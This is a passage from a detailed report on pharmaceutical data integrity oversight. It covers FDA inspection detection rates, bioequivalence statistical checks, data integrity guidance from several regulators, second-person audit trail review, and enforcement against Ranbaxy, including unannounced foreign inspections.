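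Reading more does not help when *q* is zero, as it was for anyone looking for Able's false sample weights on printouts. So *q* depends on access as well as skill, and an expert with only the printouts may do worse than a beginner who can see the stored results.

The formula assumes that inspectors draw records independently and at random, and that recognizing one falsified record is independent of recognizing the next. In practice, an inspector who doesn't know a technique will miss every example of it. Suppose one inspector in ten recognizes all the falsified records and the other nine recognize none. The average recognition rate is still 10 percent, but the chance that a randomly assigned inspector finds something in 300 records falls from 26 percent to less than 10 percent. Reading more records can never raise that chance above 10 percent, so the solution is to send a team with mixed skills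 or train the other nine.

Inspectors also target their searches when they can, rather than choosing records at random. Citeline's *FDA Advises Starting With the Lab When Sniffing Out Data Integrity* reports that FDA's Karen Takahashi advises examining the laboratory first when auditing a contract manufacturer. If 10 percent of the records in a suspicious group are falsified, an inspector who reads 30 of them and recognizes every falsified one has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Tips such as the one at Able also help inspectors narrow the search. However, a targeted search gives little information about how common falsification is overall. It can also miss fraud in a part of the company that nobody suspects, which is a reason to keep some random checks.

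The model also omits false alarms. If 3 of 300 records are falsified, an inspector who wrongly suspects 5 percent of the honest ones will investigate about 15 innocent cases. Analysts can have good reasons to move a baseline or repeat an injection, so inspectors need enough laboratory experience to recognize those reasons.

### Statistical checks on bioequivalence studies

FDA can check data from bioequivalence studies for suspicious patterns before inspectors travel. These studies test whether a generic drug behaves the same way in the body as the original. A company usually gives both products to volunteers and measures the drug in their blood at set times. Each volunteer's results form a curve that rises and falls. People absorb and clear drugs at different rates, so two volunteers should not have nearly identical curves.

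Suppose two volunteers' blood levels have a one in ten chance of matching closely at any given time, and a study takes twelve samples from each person. If the samples were independent, the chance of a match at all twelve times would be one in a trillion. The real chance is much higher because levels at neighboring times are related, and a study with many volunteers has many pairs that could match by chance. Even so, several near-perfect matches would suggest that someone copied the data or ran the same blood samples under different names.

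The FDA has used data analysis together with inspections. Inspections in 2019 and an "investigative analysis" revealed anomalous and unreliable data from Panexcell and Synchron, two contractors that ran studies for drug companies (Tampal, 2023, *Impact Assessment of FDA's Data Integrity Notifications to Sponsors*). The misconduct lasted several years and affected multiple studies, drugs and applicants.

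FDA holds the applications of all the contractor's customers and can compare them, while an inspector auditing one applicant would see only that company's studies. Drug companies cannot make this comparison either, because they normally cannot see a competitor's data. FDA's Office of Bioequivalence involves both the assessors who review applications and the investigators who visit sites. *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026) also covers common anomalies in generic drug applications and the duties of the contractors that run the studies.

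An odd pattern does not prove fraud. A labeling mix-up can also produce duplicate curves, so investigators still need the original records to find out what happened. Statistics would also do little to detect a substitution like Vitarine's. A careful forger could add random variation to copied data, although it is hard to make this realistic across many volunteers.

### What the later revisions changed

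In 2019, FDA updated the program's reporting rules and aligned them with a new division of work between its drug center and its inspection office. McDowall notes that much of the 2010 wording stayed, and he singles out the footnote on factual and contextual integrity. *FDA Updates Compliance Guide on Pre-approval Inspections for Drugs* (Brennan, 2020) repeats McDowall's observation that the guide now gave indicators of laboratory data problems. According to Spectroscopy, the revised audit objective put more emphasis on violations discovered since 2010. FDA was thus using its inspectors' findings to improve the instructions for later inspectors.

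In the 2022 revision, FDA mainly added material on other subjects: companies' quality systems, nitrosamines (a group of hazardous impurities), and ways to evaluate a factory without visiting it. By 2026 the program also had a fourth objective, to assess a company's commitment to quality while it develops a drug.

*FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes the latest changes. FDA added a flow diagram for deciding whether a factory needs a preapproval inspection, based on the factory's record, the complexity of the drug, and signals such as recalls and complaints. Instead of visiting, FDA can ask the company for records, evaluate the site remotely, or rely on another regulator's inspection report. Every preapproval inspection must include a data integrity audit, but a factory that FDA decides not to inspect does not get that audit under this program.

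FDA has limited staff, so it makes sense to send them where the risk is greatest. But a clean inspection history counts in a factory's favor, and Able had passed seven preapproval inspections. Remote checks are also weaker on contextual integrity, because a company that answers a request for records can send the files that support its application and leave out the deleted run at 10:40. An inspector in the laboratory can open the software and look for that run. FDA can order an inspection to confirm that data are reliable, but it first needs a reason to doubt them.

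On-site inspections don't guarantee detection either. Mrak reports that companies fabricated records and removed equipment while inspectors were on site. When FDA needs to watch a new drug being made, it aims to give at least 60 days' notice. That gives a company plenty of time to alter or remove paper files, but it helps less if the company's system logs every deletion.

### How the method spread between regulators

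In 2004, FDA had agreements under which authorities in Canada, Sweden and Switzerland would collect drug samples for it or help arrange their collection. It now accepts official inspection reports from the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland in place of some of its own inspections, including reports on factories elsewhere. How useful a report is to FDA depends partly on whether the foreign inspector knew how to search the laboratory's software, so FDA has an interest in how other countries train their inspectors.

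By 2015, according to ISPE, Cahilly had also taught data integrity investigations to the UK, Irish, Italian, Swiss, Canadian and Chinese regulators, the European Medicines Agency and the World Health Organization. PDA's *Monica J. Cahilly, MS Green Mountain Quality Assurance*, a later biography from another industry association, adds the Japanese and Australian regulators. Having the same teacher makes it easier for one authority to rely on another's report, but it could also lead them to miss the same problems. A second inspection by a different country would then add less than it seems to.

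The later biography also lists the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates that organizes training and joint inspections. Joint inspections should be a good way to learn to audit electronic records. An inspector who watches a colleague find a deleted run in an unfamiliar program learns something that FDA's two pages of instructions do not cover, and can use it at the next laboratory with the same software. There appear to be no published figures on how many joint inspections examined electronic records or whether the inspectors who took part found more falsification afterward.

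## How guidance was written and companies trained their own reviewers

While FDA was teaching its inspectors to search laboratory software, drug companies had to work out what those inspectors would expect, at first with little information. FDA cited Able in 2005 for not reviewing audit trails, but did not publish final guidance on who should review them, and how often, until December 2018.

### A 1978 rule with a new meaning

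The audit trail requirement comes from a CGMP regulation, 21 CFR 211.194(a)(8), under which a second person must check that the "original records" of each test are accurate, complete and in line with applicable standards, and then sign or initial them. The rule took effect in 1978, but FDA has read it to cover audit trails only since the Able case, according to a column on audit trail review in the trade magazine LCGC North America.

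FDA reasons that a chromatogram comes from an electronic file, so the file is the original record and the printout is only a partial copy. The second person who reviews the file cannot tell whether it is complete without knowing whether anyone changed or deleted part of it. The software keeps that information in the audit trail, so the second person has to read that too. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), FDA's final guidance, compares reviewing the audit trail to assessing crossed-out entries on paper.

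In 2004, a company could hardly have been sure that printouts were not enough. FDA's 2003 guidance on Part 11 had just relaxed the rules on audit trails and on laboratories that relied on printouts. In August 2010, FDA wrote in its *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* that some companies had misinterpreted the 2003 guidance to mean that printouts were always enough. A printed chromatogram generally leaves out the injection sequence, the processing settings and the audit trail, so it is not a complete copy of the data. Laboratories could still use printouts to review results or show them to inspectors, but they had to keep the electronic records and have them ready for review.

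The European Union was the first to require audit trail review in its rules. Since 2011, Annex 11, the part of its manufacturing rules that covers computerised systems, has required companies to review audit trails "regularly". But it does not strictly require companies to have an audit trail, only to consider one based on a risk assessment.

Before the guidance appeared, companies could learn what FDA objected to by reading its warning letters to other companies. A table in Rx-360's *Questions of Quality* (2018) groups such citations by the general rule that inspectors applied. Under the rule on laboratory records, it lists unofficial testing, overwritten data and the removal of instruments during an inspection. Finding such citations took work because the search tools on the FDA and European Medicines Agency (EMA) websites were "rather primitive". Technology Networks' *Data Integrity Non-Compliances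 With Chromatography Data Systems* also sorts FDA warning letters, from 2010 onward, under three groups of general rules. One of the most common violations was shared logins that gave every user an administrator's powers.

### The ALCOA principles

The guidance that followed relies on a checklist called ALCOA, under which data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. FDA links each principle to existing CGMP rules. The examples in the table are invented, except the last, which reuses the illustrative weights from the Able case.

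| Principle | What it requires | A record that fails | Some of the rules FDA cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record shows who did the work | Five analysts share a login, so nobody can tell which of them ran a test | 211.186, 211.188(b)(11) |
| Legible | People can read and understand the record for as long as the company must keep it | A result file opens only in software that the laboratory no longer has | 211.180(e) |
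| Contemporaneous | Staff make the record when they do the work | An analyst writes weights on scrap paper and copies them into the notebook that evening | 211.100(b), 211.160(a) |
| Original | The company keeps the first record or a true copy | A laboratory prints a chromatogram and deletes the file | 211.180, 211.194(a) |
| Accurate | The record matches what happened | An analyst weighs out 200 mg and enters 187.5 mg | 211.22(a), 211.68, 211.188 |

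A file can pass all five tests and still lack contextual integrity, because each record in it may be sound while a failing result is missing. An extended version, ALCOA+, therefore adds that data should be complete, consistent, enduring and available. FDA's guidance uses the original ALCOA but separately requires laboratories to keep all data for review, including failing results and obvious errors.

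### What each regulator added

The UK medicines regulator, MHRA, published the first of the main guidance texts in January 2015 and revised it two months later. It defined the terms and set out what MHRA expected of manufacturers. In MHRA's June 2015 blog post *Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) data integrity*, an inspector warned that companies concentrated on their large, complex computer systems and neglected equipment that looked simpler. For example, an infrared spectrophotometer, which identifies substances by the light they absorb, may run on software that lets the user discard a result and repeat the test with little risk of detection.

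In its 2016 guidance, the World Health Organization (WHO) advised reviewers to check every location where staff may have stored data, not just the folder they receive. It allowed staff to rely on a printed summary only after a second person had compared it with the electronic data and documented the check. McDowall considers this guidance the best regulatory explanation of ALCOA, better than WHO's own 2021 update.

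EMA published its expectations as questions and answers in August 2016. The agencies' guidance texts resemble one another partly because the same people worked on them. MHRA (2016) reported that it had helped prepare both the WHO and the EMA guidance.

FDA's draft guidance, *Data Integrity and Compliance With CGMP* (2016), answered 18 questions about the US rules. Spectroscopy (2016) pointed out that the draft was narrower than the MHRA and WHO texts, which also covered the role of management and a company's suppliers. In the final version, FDA added that executives are responsible for creating a culture in which employees report data problems.

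FDA also made some of its wording stronger. The draft suggested that the system administrator, who can alter files and settings, be independent of the people responsible for the records. The final version says the administrator "should" be independent. For small companies where one person had to do both jobs, the draft had allowed a second person to review the work or, if there was no second person, the first to recheck it alone. FDA dropped this paragraph from the final guidance, explaining in its notice that a separate guidance document already covered the topic.

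MHRA meanwhile extended its guidance beyond manufacturing to clinical trials, laboratory studies, distribution and the monitoring of side effects. It opened a consultation in July 2016 and later expected to publish around September 2017, but took until March 2018 to work through the replies. MHRA (2018) reports over 1,300 comments, although an MHRA official had earlier mentioned more than 1,500.

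PIC/S, the network of inspectorates, published its guidance in 2021. Representatives of fourteen authorities, led jointly by the UK and Australia, had worked on it since at least 2016. They wrote it for inspectors, so it gives companies a good idea of what an inspector will look for. LCGC North America quotes its section on audit trails, which calls for an independent review of each batch's audit trails, together with the other batch records, before the company releases the batch. The department that produced the data should do this review.

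### The draft revision of Annex 11

On July 7, 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on a new version of Annex 11, which EMA's inspectors had drafted with PIC/S, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. Calcott (2025) reports in *EMA Issues Revised Annex 11, New Annex 22, And Associated Documents* that the annex grew from 5 pages to 19 and the accompanying chapter on documentation from 9 to 17. The Commission also proposed a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence.

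The new Annex 11 covers audit trails, user access, security, backups and outside suppliers, including cloud services, in much more detail. Calcott, a consultant, found no surprises in it, but noticed that it seemed to leave out computer clocks, which he had often found unprotected in his audits. An analyst who can set the clock back can backdate a repeat test and pass it off as the original. McDowall calls the drafts more prescriptive and onerous, and blames the companies that went on falsifying data. Both views can be right, because even an unsurprising rule can leave companies less room to argue about what it means.

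The revision is behind schedule. EMA and PIC/S outlined it in 2022, according to *Annex 11 Draft*. In an earlier work plan, EMA aimed to have the documentation chapter ready in the first quarter of 2026. EMA's current plan, *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), lists the chapter and both annexes for the fourth quarter, and that is only the date for sending the final text to the Commission. Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* in April that the drafters had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 but had yet to review them in detail.

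On November 25, 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described all three texts as works in progress, so in early December the 2011 version of Annex 11 still applies to companies. EMA plans to train inspectors on the new texts between 2026 and 2028, so this time inspectors and companies should learn the rules at about the same time.

### Was the guidance late, or the duty old?

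Unger complains in *FDA's New Data Integrity Guidance* that FDA had enforced data integrity since the early 2000s but was "late to the game" in publishing guidance. Regulators answer that companies already had these duties. MHRA wrote in 2015 that data integrity was "not a new requirement", and FDA's guidance cites the older rules throughout.

Unger largely accepts that answer. She found nothing new in FDA's final text except one sweeping statement on audit trails. The rules require companies to review data before they release a batch, and FDA wrote that companies should review the audit trail just as often. Unger points out that electronic systems contain dozens of audit trails and argues that reading all of them before each release would be a heavy burden with no benefit to patients. For example, a log of system administrators' actions usually has no bearing on any one batch.

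FDA seems to require less than Unger feared. Another answer limits the review to audit trails that capture changes to the data in the record under review. Under a footnote, companies can decide, based on risk, how often to check other audit trails, such as logs of an instrument's status. But this distinction determines how much work thousands of reviewers do, so a footnote is a poor place for it, and FDA gave only a few examples.

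The US rules plainly required companies to keep complete records, so the regulators' case is strongest there. Their case is weaker on how often to review an audit trail and which entries matter, because nobody could have worked that out from a rule written in 1978.

Waiting had the advantage that FDA could use what its inspectors had found. FDA said it developed the guidance in response to an increase in data integrity lapses. One answer in the guidance deals with laboratories that misused system suitability tests, in which an analyst injects a standard solution to check that the instrument is working. Some laboratories injected a real sample instead, saw whether it would pass, and could then decide whether to start the official test. Guidance written in 2005 might not have covered this practice. Still, FDA explained the problem with printouts on a single web page in 2010, and it could have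 dealt with audit trails in the same way.

FDA's guidance is not legally binding, so the agency did not need it to enforce the rules. The delay therefore did little to protect companies from citations and left them with less explanation of how to avoid being cited.

Companies that sell in several countries must also compare overlapping texts. MHRA hoped common wording would help, and referred to other regulators' documents rather than repeat them. Even so, UK laboratories that run safety studies now have two texts to follow. According to MHRA's *Guidance on GxP data integrity* (2018), a 2021 document from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, takes precedence for those studies, but laboratories should keep using MHRA's as a supplement.

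### How a reviewer clears a batch

In most companies, another scientist from the same laboratory is the first to check a result. *Data Integrity in the Chromatography Laboratory, Part V* (LCGC North America, 2018), by Mark Newton and McDowall, describes how this second-person review should work. In an invented example, the approved limits for a tablet's active ingredient are 90 to 110 percent of the labeled strength, and the analyst reports 91.2 percent.

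The reviewer first uses a checklist for that test to make sure the record is complete. The checklist covers the sample records, the balance and pipette logbooks, the injection list, the stored results, and any spreadsheet calculations. The reviewer also looks for aborted and rejected runs, which an analyst may have left out. In 2018, FDA sent a warning letter to a company that had not given its reviewer the excluded data.

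Next, the reviewer checks how the sample was prepared. The weight in the software should match the balance's own record, and the pipette should have been in calibration on the day of the test.

The reviewer then opens every chromatogram on screen, ideally with the peaks on one large monitor and the audit trail on another. Overlaying the curves makes it easier to spot an unusually shaped peak. The LCGC North America column on audit trails always requires this step, even if the software reports no changes.

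A networked system can hold thousands of audit trail entries, so the reviewer cannot read them all. In "review by exception", the software flags changes to the data, for example by marking modifications yellow and deletions red, and the reviewer looks into those. Some programs also mark each peak with a code, such as "BB" if the software placed both ends of the baseline or "Bb" if a person moved the second end.

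In the example, the sample peak carries the code Bb. The audit trail shows that the software's baseline gave a failing result of 89.4 percent and that the analyst then moved the baseline, increasing the peak area by 2 percent. The reviewer checks the recorded reason and whether the software had misplaced the baseline.

The reviewer also checks whether the analyst treated the reference peak the same way. The result depends on the sample area divided by the reference area, so if both areas had grown by 2 percent, the result would still be 89.4. If the analyst adjusted only the sample without a good reason, the reviewer sends the work back, and the 89.4 becomes an out-of-specification result that the company must investigate. Peak integration is worth checking because, according to McDowall, it was involved in a quarter of FDA's data integrity citations from 2005 to 2017.

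If everything is in order, the reviewer confirms that the number reached the laboratory's information system unchanged, and signs. Few programs can record that someone has reviewed an audit trail, so the company's written procedure usually has to state that the signature covers that review. Some auditors want laboratories to print and sign the audit trail entries, but the LCGC North America column advises laboratories to refuse and ask which regulation requires it.

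Review by exception works only when the analyst has changed something. Swapping vials triggers no flag, and neither does entering a false weight the first time, which only the balance's record can expose. McDowall describes newer tricks that leave traces outside the reported run, such as injecting one or two samples to see how they look and then stopping, or blaming an instrument fault to justify starting again. To catch these, the reviewer has to compare the instrument's log with the reasons the analyst gave.

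### Skills, time and management

Newton and McDowall consider the choice of reviewer the most critical part of the process. A reviewer should have performed the test for a long time and know where it tends to go wrong. An experienced reviewer can tell from the timing of the steps whether the analyst was rushing or struggling. The reviewer must also know the software, be patient with detail, and be curious enough to follow up anything odd. They write that many people have the education and experience, but fewer have the focus and curiosity. Good reviewers therefore tend to be senior scientists, whom the laboratory also needs for other work.

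Review can also be slow. When a test uses several separate electronic systems, reviewing it can take longer than running it, according to LCGC North America. If a test takes four hours and its review takes one, one reviewer can keep up with four analysts. If the review also takes four hours, the laboratory needs as many reviewers as analysts. Mixing paper and electronic records adds to the time because the reviewer has to find the right page in each logbook. This makes it tempting to skip a record such as the pipette logbook because it has hardly ever shown a problem.

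Linked electronic systems let a reviewer trace a result to its source with a few keystrokes. But new software costs money up front, while a manager can add another paper logbook quickly and cheaply. Of the four ways reviews usually fail, Newton and McDowall hold management mainly responsible for two: giving reviewers too little time and assigning unqualified people. They also want managers to treat the errors a reviewer finds as a sign of good work, because reviewers learn to find fewer errors when a manager complains about delays.

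Drug companies' own reviewers probably check far more records than government inspectors do, but there appear to be no published surveys of how many reviewers the companies employ, what they cost or how much training they receive.

### Other checks inside the company

A reviewer can rely on the audit trail only if the people under review cannot switch it off or delete files. FDA therefore recommends giving administrator rights to someone who is not responsible for the records and keeping a list of who can do what in each system. This is fairly easy in a large company with an IT department but much harder in a laboratory with three employees.

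Quality assurance staff can then audit the reviews, for example by picking finished batches and checking whether the reviewer noticed the important changes. They can also check matters outside a single batch, such as whether someone authorized a change to the software's settings. Roche spreads this responsibility more widely by making its manufacturing, laboratory and supply departments each accountable for their own data, while a central office sets common standards.

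Many companies also bring in outsiders. FDA's guidance suggests a third-party auditor for companies that need to correct data integrity problems. *What Our Auditors Are Finding Lately*, by a consultancy called The FDA Group, reports on 33 audits in five countries between August and November 2025. The auditors found data integrity weaknesses in 25 percent of the audits and rated none of their findings, on any subject, as critical. The companies audited were the consultancy's clients and their suppliers, and some of the audits covered medical devices or clinical trials, so the figures are weak evidence about drug factories in general.

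FDA expects companies to train staff to prevent and detect data integrity problems as part of their routine CGMP training. Much of the teaching material comes from the industry. The engineers' association ISPE published guides in 2017, 2018 and 2020, and PDA published a technical report on laboratories in 2018. Agilent, which sells chromatography systems, sponsored *Data Integrity in the GxP Chromatography Laboratory, Part 2*, a collection that includes an article on second-person review (Newton and McDowall, 2018).

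Even people who attended courses were still confused about basic points. When the LCGC North America columnist asked trainees who should review audit trails, some said the laboratory, some said quality assurance, and some said the IT department.

### Signing paper without checking the data

McDowall wrote in 2025 that quality assurance staff in many organizations have "minimal expertise to review electronic records" and are content to review signed printouts. He had described the same reluctance in 2007, two years after Able. This is one consultant's judgment, though he has long experience of these laboratories. He adds that many companies, particularly larger ones, have closed their compliance gaps.

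Shujen Chen, who assesses drug quality at the FDA, said in 2022 that a weak quality unit may know that a computer system lacks controls and still not correct it (Eglovitch, 2022, *FDA officials*). More software training would not help such a unit, because its staff already know about the problem.

Signing a printout can be reasonable if a competent colleague has already checked the electronic data. The LCGC North America column argues that audit trail review is the laboratory's job, and that quality assurance should test how well the laboratory does it. FDA's guidance leaves less room for this split. It lets supervisors do some of the checking, but says the quality unit must review and approve all production and control records, including audit trails.

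Laboratory scientists understand the test best, but they work beside the analyst and may answer to the same manager. At Able, this made their signatures worthless. A quality unit is more independent, but it can check the work only if someone in it can open the software and judge whether an analyst had a good reason to move a baseline.

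## What enforcement did, and whether falsification fell

An inspector's finding changes how a company behaves only if it has consequences for the company. A Form 483 has few by itself, but FDA and the courts can follow it with severe measures. They used nearly all of these measures against Ranbaxy Laboratories, then India's largest drugmaker, in a case that took almost eight years.

### How a finding becomes a cost

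FDA can withhold approval of a company's new drugs, which is expensive for generic makers because their profits depend heavily on timing. The first company to successfully challenge a brand-name patent gets six months without other generic competitors. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), a Fortune magazine investigation, reports that the company can charge up to 80 percent of the brand-name price in those months, and that the price then drops to about 5 percent. If FDA freezes the application over doubtful data and the company loses its exclusive period, it can lose most of the profit.

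FDA can also stop a foreign factory's drugs at the US border by issuing an import alert. A consent decree goes further because it is a settlement that a judge turns into a court order, and a company that breaks it risks contempt of court.

Prosecutors can bring felony charges if a company sold adulterated drugs with intent to defraud or knowingly lied to FDA. A felony conviction under the drug law leads to mandatory debarment, the industry ban that FDA imposed on Able's managers. A felony conviction for health care fraud shuts a company out of federal health programs, which are major buyers of drugs. Other countries prosecute individuals too. McDowall mentions a British scientist jailed for three months for falsifying data.

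All these measures depend on evidence, so a company with something to hide could once have benefited from keeping inspectors out. Congress closed that gap in July 2012 with a law that treats a factory's drugs as adulterated if the factory delays, denies or limits an inspection, even if FDA finds no false records. Redica lists Fresenius Kabi Oncology and Wockhardt as the first two companies to receive warning letters on this ground, both in 2013.

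Some of the obstruction has been crude. McDowall cites a case in which a quality control manager told employees to stand shoulder to shoulder to keep an FDA investigator out of part of the laboratory. Two Chinese makers of active ingredients refused to send documents to FDA and received warning letters, according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*.

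### Ranbaxy, from a tip to a guilty plea

The Ranbaxy case began inside the company. In August 2004, its head of research, Rajinder Kumar, showed his colleague Dinesh Thakur a letter from the World Health Organization about a contractor that had tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs. Results from different patients were identical, a pattern like the ones the FDA now looks for in bioequivalence studies. Kumar asked Thakur to find out how widespread the problem was.

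Thakur's staff compared Ranbaxy's manufacturing data with its claims to regulators around the world. They found that the company had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products it had won approval for in Brazil since 2000. Kumar told a committee of the board that more than 200 products in more than 40 countries had some fabricated data, and proposed withdrawing the affected drugs. He got no support and resigned within two days. Thakur left in April 2005.

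That August, Thakur wrote to several regulators under a false name and got no reply, so he wrote directly to FDA's commissioner. FDA staff spoke to him, found him credible, and in October requested urgent inspections of Ranbaxy's factories at Paonta Sahib and Dewas. They advised inspectors to collect documents the same day they requested them, because Thakur had warned that the company fabricated records overnight. FDA then gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice, as was standard for a foreign inspection. In January 2006, Thakur reported that senior managers had moved into both factories to produce the missing paperwork.

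The inspectors who reached Paonta Sahib in February found serious problems, although FDA had given the factory a clean report in December 2004. Staff routinely discarded raw data, and a written company procedure allowed it. The chambers for testing how drugs age were full of samples that no logbook identified.

Ranbaxy later admitted how it had produced some of its stability results. *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (Florence, Luce et al., 2013) reports that the company ran tests due at intervals such as three, six and nine months on the same day. It also kept samples waiting for tests in a refrigerator at 4 degrees Celsius, while telling FDA that it was following the agreed protocol. Drugs generally break down more slowly in the cold, and tests done on one day cannot show a change over nine months, so the results could mislead even if every measurement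 was correct. Outside consultants had told Ranbaxy about these problems in 2003 and 2005.

In 2008, inspectors compared signatures on equipment cleaning records at a Ranbaxy unit with the log kept by the guards at its gate. In 14 instances, the log did not show that the person who had supposedly checked the work was present. In a warning letter that Redica excerpts, FDA noted that Ranbaxy dismissed the log as unreliable but used it to show that one of the employees had been there on other days.

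| Date | Step | Time since Thakur's first message |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | FDA inspects Paonta Sahib | 6 months |
| June 2006 | FDA stops considering new applications from Paonta Sahib | 10 months |
| February 2007 | Criminal investigators search Ranbaxy's US headquarters | 1 year 6 months |
| September 2008 | FDA restricts imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs | 3 years 1 month |
| February 2009 | FDA applies the Application Integrity Policy to Paonta Sahib | 3 years 6 months |
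| January 2012 | The government files a consent decree | 6 years 5 months |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy USA pleads guilty | 7 years 9 months |

FDA had approved 11 of the 30 restricted drugs after Thakur first made contact. The restriction did not cover drugs already in American pharmacies. David Nelson, then a congressional investigator, told Eban that FDA's own rules called for a full recall and new applications. FDA replied that it had acted appropriately on the evidence it had at the time.

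Ranbaxy caused some of the delay by refusing to hand over its consultant's audits, and in July 2008 the government asked a court to make it do so. But FDA also kept approving the company's drugs while it investigated, which is hard to reconcile with its 1991 statement that fraud in one application usually meant fraud in others.

### The settlement, and whether it was large enough

The January 2012 consent decree barred Ranbaxy from making drugs for the US market at certain factories until they met US standards. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*, the company also had to hire an outside expert to audit its applications, withdraw any that contained false data, and set up an office of data reliability. McDowall adds that false data in a new application would cost Ranbaxy $3 million per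 data set, up to $30 million.

Sixteen months later, on May 13, 2013, the subsidiary Ranbaxy USA pleaded guilty to seven felonies: one count of selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud, two of failing to file required reports, and four of making false statements to FDA. It agreed to a criminal fine of $130 million and forfeited another $20 million. Ranbaxy also paid $350 million to settle civil claims that government health programs had paid for substandard drugs.

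The $500 million total comes from this 2013 settlement, as the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) confirms in *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). McDowall mistakenly attributes it to the 2012 decree, and Redica gives the fine as $500,000.

Ranbaxy and the government agreed that the company had gained $100 million from the criminal conduct. Florence and colleagues note that the fine was at the low end of the range under federal sentencing rules. If a company gains $100 million by fraud and pays $150 million only when caught, the fraud is profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above two in three. If the penalty is the full $500 million, including the civil part, that chance only has to exceed one in five to make the fraud unprofitable. The $500 million overstates the penalty for the criminal conduct,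 because the civil part covered a longer period, and both figures leave out sales lost to the import restrictions. Still, a large penalty may not deter a company that expects to get away with fraud.

FDA's sanctions also applied to particular factories. Ranbaxy had planned to make its generic version of Lipitor, a best-selling cholesterol drug, at an Indian plant that FDA then blacklisted. It moved production to a US plant that was not under investigation, and in November 2011 FDA let it keep its six months of exclusive sales. Eban reports that these sales brought in $600 million in revenue, which is more than the whole settlement, though the profit would have been smaller. But the decree made Ranbaxy give up exclusivity for three other drugs awaiting approval.

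Prosecutors convicted several people at the much smaller Able but charged no Ranbaxy executives. The effect of debarment on Ranbaxy was unclear because the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo had agreed to buy control of it in 2008. A sanction that falls on a subsidiary or a new owner does little to deter the managers who gave the orders.

### What insiders contribute

Inspectors had visited both Able and Ranbaxy without finding the fraud before insiders told FDA where to look. Insiders need access to the right records, though. Kathy Spreen, an executive in Ranbaxy's US office, became suspicious because blood-level curves for the company's drugs matched the brand-name curves almost perfectly. She repeatedly asked colleagues in India for the underlying data but never received it. Thakur could go further because his job gave him and his staff a reason to compare files from across the company.

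Reporting was hard on Thakur, who was out of work and so afraid for his family that he posted a guard outside his home around the clock. In 2007, he sued Ranbaxy under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. He received about $48.6 million, or 21 percent of the federal share of the civil settlement. He told Eban that he had not known what a whistleblower was until he found legal help in 2007, so the prospect of a reward cannot explain his first letters, though it may well have helped him and his lawyer persist.

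A federal appeals court later made such suits harder in Rostholder v. Omnicare, which Genovesi explains in *U.S. FDA Continues Data Integrity Focus*. A private plaintiff argued that drugs made in violation of CGMP did not qualify for government payment. The court disagreed because government programs pay for any approved drug. It required plaintiffs to show a false statement or a fraudulent course of conduct. An employee who can prove that a company lied to FDA may still have a case, but one who can only show sloppy records probably does not.

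FDA still relies on outside information to choose some of its inspections. Agency officials told the Government Accountability Office that FDA was receiving more information that can trigger for-cause inspections, and that these inspections are more likely to find deficiencies (*Drug Safety*, 2024).

### Arriving without notice

US factories generally get no warning of an inspection, while foreign ones may get up to 12 weeks' notice. FDA gives notice abroad partly because it has to arrange visas, travel and translators. A GAO official told Congress that inspectors who announce themselves are less likely to see how a factory works on an ordinary day, RAPS reported.

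Advance notice of an inspection can matter even when the records are electronic. In a 2017 warning letter to Divi's Laboratories, FDA wrote that the company had switched on the audit trails of some systems only the day before the inspection. In a 2013 case, an analyst admitted deleting failing results from the laboratory's database in January, before the inspectors came. Redica's excerpts do not include how much notice was given in either case, but both cases show why a few weeks' notice could be useful to a company.

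FDA tried dropping long advance notice of inspections in India in 2014 and 2015. The trial revealed significant problems, and FDA discontinued it, according to *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency*. In March 2022, FDA began a larger pilot in India and China to compare two kinds of inspection. Factories in one group get at least eight weeks' notice, while those in the other get at most 72 hours' notice and sometimes less than an hour. FDA plans about 250 inspections of each kind, in three phases. It records the cost and the number and type of violations, and surveys the investigators who take part.

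By May 2024, FDA had started 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. Across both countries, it had started 44 percent of the planned unannounced inspections but only 13 percent of the announced ones. Travel restrictions, visa rules and new national security laws had slowed the work in China. Unannounced inspections also require more of FDA's scarce staff, because it sends two investigators on each one for safety, where one used to do most inspections alone.

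According to GAO, an internal evaluation of the first phase in India covered practical difficulties. FDA's team twice arrived to find another country's regulator already there. One factory had gone out of business, and staff at another said they weren't ready. FDA sent the teams assigned to those two factories to other factories the next day.

RAPS reported that FDA paused the pilot after laying off thousands of employees on April 1, 2025, including people who arranged inspection travel. In May, FDA announced that it would expand unannounced foreign inspections. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025), an October presentation by an FDA official, reported that the pilot was about 61 percent complete and the evaluation was still in progress.

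FDA has expanded unannounced inspections quickly. FDA (2026) reported in August that their share of its inspections in India had risen from 47 percent in fiscal year 2025 to 87 percent so far in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In China, the share rose from 19 to 61 percent. FDA has largely adopted the method before publishing any comparison of what announced and unannounced inspections find. There are strong general reasons for surprise visits, but nobody outside FDA can say how much more falsification they uncover. This will become harder to find out, because fewer announced inspections remain for comparison.

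### Why more citations can mean less falsification

FDA's published citations and warning letters look like a natural way to check whether falsification fell. However, a citation requires both a problem and an inspector who finds it:

citations = number of inspections × share of factories with a problem × chance that an inspector finds it

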